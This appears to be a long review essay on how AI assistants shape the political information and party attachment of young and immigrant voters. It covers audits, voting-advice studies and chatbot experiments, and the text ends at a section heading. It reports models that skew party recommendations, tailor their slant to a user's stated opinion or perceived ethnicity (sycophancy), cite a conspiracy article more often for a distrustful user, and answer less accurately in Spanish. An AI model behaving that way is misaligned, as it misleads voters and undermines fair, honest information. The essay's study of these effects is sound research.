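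The two methods give similar results about what people want. In about 65% of the political messages in Zu's collections, people asked for information or an explanation, and in 9% they stated an opinion or argued a point. In WildChat, government services came up about four times as often as elections. A new citizen's first political exchange with an assistant may well be about a tax form or a benefit, and she might not call it political in a survey.

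In WildChat, 2.6% of conversations with a single user message included politics, compared with 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Zu suggests that politics comes up as people work through a problem, but longer conversations also have more chances to include a political message. If every message had an independent 2.6% chance of being political, about 25% of eleven-message conversations would include one. The increase is weak evidence that long conversations about homework or personal problems tend to drift into politics.

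Zu classified only what users wrote. If a student asks why rents are high and the assistant brings up a party's housing policy, this method covers her question but not what she read about the party. A study of replies could measure this exposure. WildChat also records users' approximate locations, so researchers could look for political questions in Korean from people in the United States, although language alone would not identify immigrants.

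### How far people trust the answers

In the updating formula, a source's influence depends on how reliable the user thinks it is. The Reuters Institute found that 20% of people across the countries it surveyed trusted news from chatbots. The figure was 44% among people who used chatbots and 17% among those who didn't. Using assistants may lead people to trust them, or people may start using assistants because they already trust them. One round of interviews isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

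Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. That figure depends on users noticing mistakes, and someone new to a country's politics will notice fewer of them.

Young voters in the Change Research poll were much more willing to use a chatbot than older ones, but trusted it only slightly more than voters in general. Among voters under 35, 31% thought AI tools were at least as accurate as candidates' own information, compared with 28% of all voters and 37% of voters of color. Being as accurate as candidates is a modest standard, since another 36% of all voters thought neither source was accurate.

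### Replacing people or adding to them

Friends and family are still a much more common source of political information than assistants. In the same poll, 62% of voters expected to learn about candidates from discussions with friends, family or colleagues, about four times the share who expected to use a chatbot. In Pew's August survey, only 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. Because people can use both, these figures don't show whether some assistant users now talk about politics less with other people.

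The voters the New York Times interviewed mostly used assistants instead of reading. Rikki Powers, a 31-year-old Democrat in Baltimore, estimated that researching the ballot took an hour with Claude, down from 20 hours the time before. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, used AI to compare school board candidates and then checked his choices with friends who knew local politics better.

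Children may be more inclined to go to an assistant first. Nearly a quarter of 9- to 17-year-olds would ask a chatbot about schoolwork before asking a trusted adult, according to *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (Prothero, 2026). In an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organization, more than a third of young people had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

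Gallup's researchers warn that their figures can't show whether AI companionship adds to human relationships or replaces them. About 93% of the young people they surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few were relying on AI alone. To find out whether assistants displace political talk, researchers would need to interview the same families before and after a child starts using one.

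The effect probably depends on how much a family already talked about politics. An assistant can't displace much political talk in a home like Luis's, where there was none. If Pedro's parents could have asked an assistant in Spanish, they would have relied less on him to translate, but the family might also have talked about politics less.

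## What assistants tell people who have not chosen a side

Researchers use audits to study what people like Luis or the 18-year-old would read if they asked an assistant about an election. In an audit, researchers ask an assistant fixed questions and measure the political pattern of its answers. The same assistant can look partisan in one kind of audit and fair in another.

### Four kinds of audit

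Most audits have treated assistants as survey respondents. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) put 46 policy questions from a large American election survey to 41 models and placed the models on the same political scale as 60,000 people who had taken the survey. Zilinsky (2026), in *Measuring Partisan Bias and Issue Ownership in AI Models*, cites two other studies in which models' answers to survey questions were left-wing, if taken as opinions.

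Such a test shows which answer a model gives when it has to pick one. But few new voters ask an assistant whether it supports gun control. They are more likely to ask what the arguments are, and a model that answers "agree" on a questionnaire may still explain both sides fairly. Zilinsky objects that a chatbot has no opinions or voting rights, and recommends testing it on realistic requests for help.

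Researchers can also ask models for ordinary writing. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports that when Röttger and colleagues had models write English texts about disputed issues, the texts were much closer to the views of Democrats than to those of Republicans. So a lean on a questionnaire can also appear in prose. Other tasks reveal patterns that a questionnaire would not predict. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models label news articles. The models often called neutral articles left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19% of far-left content but only 2% of far-right content.

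Researchers can also ask an assistant whom to vote for, or let people judge its answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people thought nearly every model's answer leaned left. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the slant people saw. The study found Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, but companies have since replaced the models it tested.

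Such ratings are less useful for judging what someone who has not chosen a side would notice. A person who has never heard a side's best argument won't miss it when an answer leaves it out, though people with firm views on that side can tell. The ratings can also make an accurate answer look biased if one party disputes a settled fact.

### Voting advice for 6,022 Germans

Voting advice applications such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, one of the most widely used, compare a user's policy views with the positions of parties. They mostly attract young, well-educated people who already follow politics. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do the same job, since an assistant might reach people who would never look for a special application.

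They used a survey taken after Germany's 2025 federal election. Respondents had placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 11 on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth, and had rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini these answers in batches of 20 people, without their age or education, and asked which party each person should vote for. They compared its advice with a formula that uses experts' estimates of where seven parties stand:

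fit with a party = −(sum over the issues of importance × distance between voter and party)

A voter's fit with party j is −Σ wᵢ|xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|, where xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is the party's position and wᵢ is how much the issue matters to the voter. Perfect agreement scores 0, and every disagreement lowers the score. The voter and parties in the example below are invented. Higher values of xᵢ and zᵢⱼ mean favoring lower taxes, less immigration and putting growth before the climate.

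| | Taxes | Immigration | Climate | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter's position (importance) | 6 (2) | 9 (5) | 7 (3) | |
| Party A | 7 | 8 | 7 | −(2 + 5 + 0) = −7 |
| Party B | 8 | 11 | 10 | −(4 + 10 + 9) = −23 |
| Party C | 4 | 4 | 3 | −(4 + 25 + 12) = −41 |

The formula picks Party A. Suppose the voter had chosen Party C and an assistant now recommends Party B. Party B fits her 18 points better than Party C but 16 points worse than Party A. So advice can be better than someone's own choice and still be skewed toward one party.

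Gemini's advice would have improved the fit between voter and party for just over half of the voters and worsened it for about 12%. For just over a third, Gemini named the party they had already voted for. The average gain was 7.84 points, about the same as moving 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. Gemini agreed with the formula for just under 70% of voters.

When Gemini and the formula disagreed, Gemini often recommended the far-right AfD. It recommended the AfD to 29% of voters, compared with the formula's 19%, and fewer than 15% of voters had voted for the party. It recommended the far-left Die Linke to under 2%, compared with the formula's 5%, and hardly ever recommended the BSW, a small party that is hard to place on the left or right. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or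 the pro-market FDP. Gemini recommended the centre-left SPD to most of the people whom the formula had matched with Die Linke.

On a second run, Gemini gave 85% of people the same advice and each party's total was practically unchanged, so random variation doesn't explain this. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data, or that Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts. Gemini may also use a different rule, matching people to the party that pushes hardest in the direction they want. The voter in the example wants less immigration, so this rule would choose Party B, even though Party A is closer to what she wants. Political scientists have proposed both rules as accounts of how people vote, so the formula is a useful benchmark but not the one correct answer.

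The predicted gain in fit was 43% larger for voters with the least political interest than for those with the most, and 32% larger for those with the least schooling than for those with the most. Measured against the formula, Gemini's advice was about equally good whatever people's interest or schooling. The less interested gained more because their own votes had matched their views on these three issues less well, and some of them may have had good reasons for those votes, such as their views on a fourth issue.

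The study also left out 1,315 of the survey's 7,337 respondents because they reported no vote to compare with Gemini's advice. That group probably includes many unattached people. Even among voters, the method assumes that everyone has policy views to match. If a voter answers 6 on all three issues because she has never thought about them, and gives each an importance of 1, the formula still picks Party A (−4) over Party C (−7) and Party B (−11). Gemini couldn't suggest that she find out more first, because the prompt required it to write only one party's name.

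### Advice for people who favour neither party

Zilinsky's audit used questions closer to those that someone who has not chosen a side might ask. In it, 12 models advised invented American users on whether to vote for a Democrat or a Republican. *LLMs as voting advice machines*, a page on the project, reports that when users described views or habits that clearly fitted one party, the models named that party in all 700 cases in which they gave a recommendation.

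The models treated users with no clear match less evenly. When users said they sometimes agreed with each party, or were conservative on economic issues and liberal on social ones, the models recommended the Democrats in 42% of answers and the Republicans in 34%. When users said they agreed with neither party or felt "politically homeless", the models recommended the Democrats in 28% of answers and the Republicans in 15%. Six models leaned Democratic with these users, while those from xAI and DeepSeek tended to recommend the Republicans. The models named neither party in more than half of their answers to these users, which seems the right response to someone who has given no reason to prefer one.

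People who feel politically homeless may have firm views that neither party shares. In another of Zilinsky's tests, which may be closer to how a new voter talks, users mentioned a single worry, such as crime, high taxes or school shootings. The models that gave a recommendation tended to name the party known for that issue. But a new citizen who is worried about crime might want longer sentences or more youth clubs, and a good adviser would ask which before naming a party.

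In Europe, chatbots have favoured parties from across the political spectrum. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which chatbots advised fictitious voters whose views came from Danish candidates' answers to a questionnaire. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never recommended Venstre, the Conservatives or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. The Dutch data protection authority warned that chatbots "consistently fail" as voting aids (University of Amsterdam, 2025). According to Tech Policy Press, the authority later found that chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones for the municipal elections of March 2026. A shortage of text about local parties may explain that gap, but a similar shortage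 can't explain why some models never put Venstre first, since it is one of Denmark's oldest and largest parties.

Some companies discourage their assistants from recommending candidates, but users can often get a recommendation anyway. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes an NPR test in which four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pushed. The Philadelphia Inquirer described a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep a Republican from becoming mayor and asked Claude for strategic options. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. She had supplied the goal herself, but with a user who has not chosen a side, the assistant would have to ask for a goal or assume one.

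### Slant without a recommendation

An assistant can favour a party without recommending it. If someone asks about raising the minimum wage, the answer might leave out the evidence on job losses, which is a slanted choice of facts. It might call one side's arguments "findings" and the other's "claims", which is framing. Or it might cover both sides fully but begin with three paragraphs for one, and many people will stop reading before they reach the other.

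*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such slants depend on the user. The researchers asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items, each containing evidence for both a left-leaning and a right-leaning view. Three models, two of which were among the 13, graded the responses. When the user gave no opinion, 9% of the responses omitted one side's facts or arguments, and 18% treated one position as the only defensible one. When the user added a strongly worded opinion, these figures rose to 28% and 38%.

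Someone with settled political views would mostly hear an assistant confirm them. The effect could be larger for someone who has not chosen a side. If she repeats an opinion she heard from a friend yesterday, the assistant may treat it as her own and leave out the arguments that would have helped her decide whether she agreed.

The models varied a lot, however. On a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), Llama 3.3's responses to right-leaning and left-leaning users differed by about 10 points, while Qwen3-32B's differed by only 1. Kimi K2.5's responses moved away from the user's opinion. Few of the 13 models were leading ones, and the automated graders' scores matched human ratings only moderately well in a check of 100 responses.

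*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested which sources six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic cited. Each model answered five questions about the 2026 midterms using the same ten search results: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one article containing a false claim or conspiracy theory. With no information about the user, all six models leaned left in the first three sources they cited. That could be a political preference or a judgement about which articles were more reliable or relevant.

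Hagar then added one-sentence notes like those an assistant might save from earlier conversations. A note that the user liked a publisher put that publisher among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers out of every 100. The OpenAI models cited about three sources per answer, so the note often determined whether the publisher appeared at all. The Anthropic models cited about seven, and the note mostly moved the publisher up the list. A change in order can matter as much as an omission if the reader opens only the first link.

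### Guessing a user's politics

Someone new to politics may tell an assistant nothing about her views but still reveal enough about herself for a model to guess how she might vote. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) describes how models link demographic details to likely beliefs and choices, and uses these links to reconstruct election results. It is less clear whether assistants make such guesses without being asked.

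Fu and colleagues described the user to the models as one of nine political types, such as "Committed Conservatives", but gave no opinion. All 13 models shifted toward the views they associated with that type. Kimi K2.5 moved by as much as 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. These responses omitted one side's facts 20% of the time, compared with 28% for responses to a stated opinion, so users may find this slant harder to notice. The description sometimes outweighed what the user wrote. When a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, two models still moved about 7 points to the right.

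But these descriptions come close to stating the user's politics, and the prompt said the analysis was for that user. A Korean surname is a much weaker clue. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested clues to ethnicity and gender on two models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, using factual questions that have become political, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense. Both models gave answers classed as liberal more often to Hispanic users than to white users, and more often to women than to men. They gave conservative answers more often to Black users than to white users.

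The result for Black users is surprising, because Black Americans vote overwhelmingly for Democrats. If the models were only matching their answers to each user's likely party, the difference should have gone the other way. Whatever the cause, assistants should not give new citizens different information about the weather because of their ethnicity.

When researchers ask models outright to guess people's politics, the guesses can be crude. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four older models used indirect demographic clues and called most people liberal, often 80% or more of a group. GPT-4o mini did so almost every time, whatever the person's ethnicity. An assistant that assumed its users were liberal would misjudge many of them, though it would treat ethnic groups alike.

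Hagar's results are more reassuring, and they come from much newer models. A note that the user was a college professor (a heavily Democratic occupation) or a real estate broker (a heavily Republican one) had no significant effect on the political balance of the sources. A note that the user was a Republican shifted the sources to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. The shift for a Democrat was smaller and may have been due to chance. So these models seem to respond more to a stated party than to a hint of one. But Hagar looked at sources, not wording, and did not test names, ethnicity or neighbourhoods, even though an American's address can suggest a party at least as well as many occupations do.

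Another of Hagar's notes described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the midterms. With this note, the cited sources shifted to the right about as much as they did for a Republican. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the article with a false claim or conspiracy theory in 54% of its answers, up from 24%, while the OpenAI models never cited it. Citing an article doesn't mean endorsing it, and either the distrust or the theory could have caused the change. But if mentioning distrust was enough, an assistant could treat an immigrant who learned to distrust the news under a dictatorship as though she had taken a side in American politics, which her distrust alone doesn't show.

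Stereotypes about the parties could also mislead a newcomer. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' estimates of Democrats' and Republicans' views with the views that members of each party reported. The models tended to place Republicans too far to the right and Democrats too far to the left. If people join a party because they recognize themselves among its supporters, as Green and his colleagues argue, exaggerated descriptions could make both parties look less welcoming than they are.

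### Voting facts in English and Spanish

Before the 2026 midterms, several audits checked whether assistants gave people correct information about elections. Their headline figures differ widely:

| Audit | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | May | At least one factual error, on questions about elections | Nearly 36% |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | June | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, on voting in English | 29% |
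| Innovating for the Public Good | October | Outdated or inaccurate, on voting | 13.9% |

The first figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the second from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), and the third from *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The last two audits' results are closer than they look in the table, because the second figure falls to 12% if incomplete answers don't count as errors.

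Both also found large differences between assistants. In June, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time in English, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. In October, one in ten of ChatGPT's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft Copilot and one in three for Claude. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the October findings.

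De la Fuente and colleagues asked six models the same questions about voting in ten states in English and Spanish. The share of accurate and complete answers was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish, and every model did worse in Spanish. Most of the gap came from omissions, such as a missing deadline, rather than false statements. When asked whether people could vote by mail, the models gave accurate and complete answers 42% of the time in Spanish, 35 percentage points less than in English.

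Gardner's figures are consistent with this. Spanish questions about voting led to a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. When Spanish answers cited an official source, only 15% of the links led to a page in Spanish. A company can fix some of these problems by supplying better information. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced in October that ChatGPT could draw on voting information compiled with election officials, "across languages".

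These audits measured accuracy, not political slant. The models rejected 91% of false claims about elections in English and 89% in Spanish. But errors that don't favour a party can still have a partisan effect. If people who ask in Spanish vote differently from those who ask in English, and more of them miss a deadline, one party will lose more votes than the other.

Translation can also put some parties at a disadvantage. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, by Lerner and Yvon, reports that models translated European Parliament speeches from the traditional left and right better than those from the radical left, the far right and the Greens. A new citizen who has an assistant translate each party's leaflet might therefore find some parties harder to follow and think less of them.

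## Experiments with chatbots built to inform

Several teams have run experiments to find out how people are affected by chatbots meant to explain parties, candidates or ballot measures without favouring a side. Audits measure only what assistants write, and a new voter may forget an answer, doubt it or never act on it.

### Unaffiliated Americans under 35

Semra Sevi, Donald Green and Yamil Velez ran the most direct test. Green had helped develop the group-belonging account in *Partisan Hearts and Minds*. Older Americans vote more than young ones and are far more likely to identify with a party, and Sevi, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, wondered whether clearer information about the parties would help close that gap. In a university news article, Macdonald (2026) describes the team's three experiments with nearly 2,900 politically unaffiliated voters under 35. The project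 began during the pandemic with videos that young voters watched over Zoom. A chatbot could reach many more of them and discuss the policies each one cared about.

People's knowledge of where the parties stand rose by about 13 percentage points on the issues they cared about and about 4 points on others. But the researchers found little effect on party preference or voting intention. Sevi says there was no effect on "taking up a party as a result of this knowledge."

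The gap between 13 and 4 points suggests that people mostly learned particular facts. Some may also have inferred others, since someone who learns that a party wants higher taxes on the rich can make a fair guess about its view of the minimum wage.

It is less clear how close to zero the effect on preference was. The title of an early version of the paper, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), also includes the claim that these applications "do not change party evaluations," but the abstract describes "weaker effects" on evaluations and vote preferences. The largest experiment had 2,000 participants. If half used the chatbot, a simple comparison of the two halves would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so it could easily miss a real shift of 2 points. A shift that small would still matter if millions of people used such a tool before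 a close election.

### How a chatbot answers from fixed documents

The chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from a chosen collection of documents as well as from what it learned in training. Sevi's team used party platforms, speeches and voter guides. A typical system works like this:

1. Developers split the documents into short passages.
2. A model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
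3. When a user asks a question, the same model turns the question into a list of numbers.
4. The program finds the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's.
5. It gives those passages to the language model along with the question and an instruction to rely on them.
6. The language model writes the answer.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, where q is the question's list and p is the passage's:

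similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a question about the minimum wage becomes (0.9, 0.1), a passage about wages becomes (0.8, 0.2) and a passage about border security becomes (0.1, 0.9). The question's similarity to the wage passage is 0.74 / 0.75, or about 0.99, and its similarity to the border passage is 0.18 / 0.82, or about 0.22. The program therefore forwards the wage passage.

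Retrieval makes invented answers less likely, but the program may still pick an irrelevant or outdated passage, or the language model may misread a good one. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that American election rules differ between states and thousands of local jurisdictions, so a passage about the wrong place could cause someone to miss a deadline.

The choice of documents also affects how fair the answers are. A party's platform describes the party in its own words, so a chatbot that relied only on platforms could tell an 18-year-old what each party promises, but not whether the party kept the promises it made at the last election.

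Ordinary assistants draw on a much wider range of material. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI tools for elections should ideally use a curated and verified database instead of drawing on the whole internet. His team's chatbot may therefore have produced better results than a new voter would get from an ordinary assistant.

### Questionnaires for young Belgians

Voting advice applications informed voters long before chatbots did. In *Voting Advice Application Use Increases Party Position Knowledge*, Matthieu, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) compared a general application with one for young people. They ran the test in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, in April 2024, just before the public could use either application. Voting is compulsory there, and 16- and 17-year-olds were about to vote in a European election for the first time. The youth version covered subjects such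 as student jobs, explained current policy, gave arguments for and against each proposal and let users swipe through the statements.

The researchers then asked participants aged 16 to 30 whether each of seven parties supported each of six proposals, and counted "don't know" as a wrong answer. The general application made no difference. Users of the youth application had an estimated 30% chance of answering correctly, compared with 28% for people who had used neither application. In a separate calculation for the three proposals that the youth application covered, the estimates were 22% for its users and 19% for people who had used neither.

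Uneven dropout could have distorted these results. The analysis included about 86% of the people assigned to use neither application but only 64% of those assigned to use one, who had to return for a second survey. Those who returned may have been more interested in politics. But users of the general application also had to return, and they scored no better than the comparison group, so the small gain from the youth application is probably real.

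The gap between the Americans' 13-point gain and the Belgians' gain of 2 or 3 points doesn't show that conversation works better than a questionnaire, because the tests were very different. The Americans had two main parties to learn about, and knowing where one stands often reveals where the other does. They also talked about issues they had chosen themselves, while the Belgians went through 35 statements and then answered questions about only a few of them.

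The Belgians' starting knowledge was uneven. Without using either application, 85% knew what the radical-right Vlaams Belang thought about making it easier to migrate safely to Europe, but only 8% knew the position of the socialist party Vooruit. Parties with extreme positions were generally easier to identify. The youth application did not clearly teach people more about some parties than others, so it probably left much of this imbalance in place.

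Jacobs, Matthieu and Walgrave (2026), in *Vote advice applications increase young users' ideological knowledge*, used the same applications and youth panel to study a more general kind of knowledge, the meaning of "left-wing" and "right-wing". They described a fictional party and asked participants which label fit it. Nobody could have heard of the party or already liked it, so participants had to understand the labels. Those who had used an application did better, especially if they had used the youth version.

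People with less education and less interest in politics gained the most. This is encouraging for unattached people, and it fits Taeku Lee's argument that newcomers must find political categories meaningful before they can choose between them. But the panel overrepresented educated and politically interested people, so its less interested members may have known more than many young people outside it.

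### Conversation, search and reading

People who don't ask a chatbot about politics may search the web instead. Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned 1,147 people in Britain to research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19) with either a chatbot or a search engine. Before and after, participants rated how far they agreed with 16 statements, half true and half false. Both methods made people better at telling true statements from false ones. The chatbot group took 17.9 minutes on average, and the search group took 19.8.

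The researchers conclude that people learned as much from conversation as from search, but their results are too uncertain to show this. On the scale of their statistical model, research improved people's judgement by 0.26, and the two methods differed by 0.02. The uncertainty interval for that difference runs from -0.09 to 0.13. To show that the methods are equivalent, the whole interval would have to fall between -0.05 and 0.05, the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. Chatbots could be better than search by as much as half the improvement that research produced, or worse by as much as about a third of it.

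Researching a topic also changed people's opinions, even though nobody intended the information to persuade them. They agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, to about the same extent with either method. The available evidence on these topics may have favoured the progressive statements, or the sources may have leaned that way. The study did not measure party identification, so it doesn't show whether these changes drew anyone closer to a party.

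In a second trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to agree with users or to argue for a randomly chosen side. These instructions made no clear difference to what people believed, although chatbots that argue for a side have changed opinions in other experiments. The trials took place in one country and used models without web search. People in the search group could use ordinary search engines, which may have shown some of them AI-written summaries.

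Another way to test the effect of conversation is to compare it with an article that has the same content. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, with 5,432 registered American voters in the last days of the 2024 campaign. An AI system rebutted certain rumours in advance, such as claims that large numbers of non-citizens were voting. Some participants read the rebuttal as an article and others discussed it with a chatbot.

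Overall, the explanations reduced belief in the rumours, and the effect remained when researchers contacted people again after the election. The articles worked about as well as the chatbots, but only a tenth of participants were assigned to read one, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. If conversation adds little to what people would learn from reading the same information, chatbots may help mainly by finding the right information for each person.

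California's official guide to its November 2024 ballot measures was 144 pages long. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 California voters either the guide's text on one measure or a chatbot that answered from the same text. People who used the chatbot were 18% more accurate and 10% faster on questions whose answers lay deep in the guide. The chatbot did not help with basic questions, whose answers came near the beginning.

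Participants could consult their source during this quiz, so it tested how well they could find an answer as much as what they had learned. A week later they took a similar quiz without the source, and the chatbot group, which had scored higher the first time, scored the same as the other group. Both groups may still have remembered some of what they read.

Other effects could matter more to someone new to politics. Chatbot users were about half as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer. They spent 80% longer looking into a question they had said was important to their vote, and were more likely to explore other measures on the ballot. An assistant that makes people curious could influence what they learn long after they have forgotten its answers.

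### Feeling informed

Some researchers ask people whether they learned anything instead of testing them. Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, gave 331 Germans a chatbot in the week before the 2024 European election. It used GPT-4o with a set of instructions and no retrieval. Users could first ask it anything. The chatbot then asked for their views on ten policy statements and ranked the parties they had selected. The median session lasted about 10 minutes, and 39% of users completed all ten statements.

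Users generally agreed that they understood the political landscape better, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. People without a degree had about twice the odds of reporting a higher gain as people with a master's degree or more, which could mean that the chatbot helped those who needed it most. The ratings probably also reflect how people felt about the technology, since people who liked AI had about three times the odds of reporting a higher gain as those who disliked it. The study had no comparison group, and 88% of participants had already used Wahl-O-Mat, so few were new to voting advice.

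About 31% of users' questions concerned a particular party, such as what the centre-right CDU stands for, and 23% concerned a policy topic. Only 3% fell into a miscellaneous group that included questions about how to decide whom to vote for. One user told the researchers, "it hasn't changed my opinion, but it has helped me categorize parties." Users further to the right were more likely to think the chatbot was biased.

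*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measured confidence and knowledge separately, before and after people in the United States and India discussed political issues with a chatbot. Some of the Americans used Spanish. The paper's subtitle is "Engagement and Efficacy Matter More Than Explanations," where efficacy means people's belief that they can understand and influence politics. If this is right, a clear explanation may not be enough for someone who thinks politics is not for people like her.

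### Voting differently without joining a party

People may use what they learn to choose a candidate without feeling any closer to a party. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide that drew on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site. Before the 2024 election, the team tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. The test was demanding because the comparison group used whatever source of election information they preferred.

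People who used the AI guide reported a stronger intention to vote, less hostility toward the other party and a closer match between their policy views and the candidates they chose. They also rated the guide as accurate and unbiased, although someone new to politics can't easily judge either. The closer match suggests that information changed some people's choices, but people might also have adjusted their views to fit candidates they already liked. People who intend to vote may not do so, and when Ash and colleagues asked people after the election whether they had voted, they found no clear effect of their chatbot.

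*The “opinion matching effect” (OME)* cites a review of 22 studies with more than 70,000 users, which found that ordinary voting advice applications influenced vote choice, increased turnout and modestly increased knowledge. Some of these effects may reflect who chooses to use the applications. Matthieu and colleagues note that experiments tend to find much smaller gains in knowledge than surveys of people who chose to use one.

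Sevi's team found almost the opposite pattern, with a large gain in knowledge and little change in preference. The difference may arise because voting advice applications usually end with a ranking of parties, which users can follow without learning why a party came first. One German participant in Zhu and colleagues' study admitted looking only at the percentages that Wahl-O-Mat gave each party. If this explanation is right, a list with one party at the top may influence a new voter more than a careful account of what all the parties want.

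### Why knowledge did not lead to a party

Sevi thinks polarization may explain why young Americans who learned about the parties did not join one. The largest experiment took place close to the 2024 election, and participants may not have wanted to take a side in such a hostile contest. This is plausible, but polarization can also push people toward a party. Tyler and Iyengar found that American children were more likely to share their parents' party in 2019 than in 1980. Perhaps hostility draws children from partisan homes to a party and puts off the remaining young people, the group Sevi studied.

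The conversation may also have been too short. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign the length or number of conversations as well as access to the chatbot. People who chose to talk longer were probably more interested in politics to begin with, so comparing them with people who soon gave up would not isolate the effect of length. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) makes the general point that randomly assigning people to a chatbot shows the effect of being assigned to it, not the effect of what they then discuss.

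The chatbot may instead have left out what attracts people to a party. It explained policies but didn't invite anyone to belong, whereas a 60-second advertisement with a friendly speaker quickly changed how Mexican immigrants rated the parties. The group-belonging account would predict this difference. But as far as Macdonald describes Sevi's experiments, no group received an invitation instead of information, so the result is consistent with the account but doesn't confirm it.

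The updating account can also explain the result. Suppose a young woman learns that she agrees with the Democrats on three of five issues and with the Republicans on two. On a scale from -1 (entirely for the Republicans) to 1 (entirely for the Democrats), that is a signal of 0.2. If she has almost no earlier view, with a precision of 0.5, and gives the conversation a precision of 1, she moves to 0.2 / 1.5, or about 0.13. If years of mixed news have left her neutral with a precision of 20, she moves only to 0.2 / 21, or about 0.01. People under 35 without a party include both kinds, and the second would hardly move whatever the chatbot told them.

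Averages can also hide movement, because people who move toward the Democrats can offset people who move toward the Republicans. To detect this, researchers would have to check whether each person moved toward the party closest to her own views. But offsetting can't explain why people did not take up a party at all, since new Democrats and new Republicans would both have counted as taking one up.

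Sevi concludes, more optimistically, that "issues do matter" to voters, although researchers have long argued that people vote for the party. The knowledge gains support this only weakly. They show that people readily learn about issues they care about, but if issues strongly influenced party preference, this learning would probably have changed their preferences more.

Party ties may take longer to form. Someone who uses what she learned to choose a candidate this year may feel closer to the candidate's party after voting for it twice more. An experiment around one election can't detect that, or show the effects of asking an assistant about politics every week for years. The near-zero effect also came from a deliberately neutral chatbot, and a slanted one could still be harmful. The 13-point gain in knowledge suggests that people accept much of what an informational chatbot tells them, which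 would make errors or omissions more serious.

Sevi plans to take the chatbot into Canadian high schools and to work with newly arrived immigrants. According to Macdonald, Sevi expects that Canadians might be more willing to adopt a party because their politics is less polarized. If they are, polarization will look like a better explanation, but the difference could also arise because Canada has more parties, or because the students will be younger and learning with a teacher. For immigrants, the chatbot may have to answer in a language in which the parties have published little, so the quality of its translations could affect their impressions of each party.

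## Experiments with chatbots that argue or lean

Sevi's chatbot was deliberately neutral, and it hardly changed which party young Americans preferred. Other researchers have told chatbots to take a side. Some of these chatbots argued for a candidate or policy, as a campaign worker would. Others answered ordinary questions with a slant that users often missed, which is closer to what could happen when an 18-year-old asks an assistant about a tax proposal.

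### Chatbots that backed a candidate

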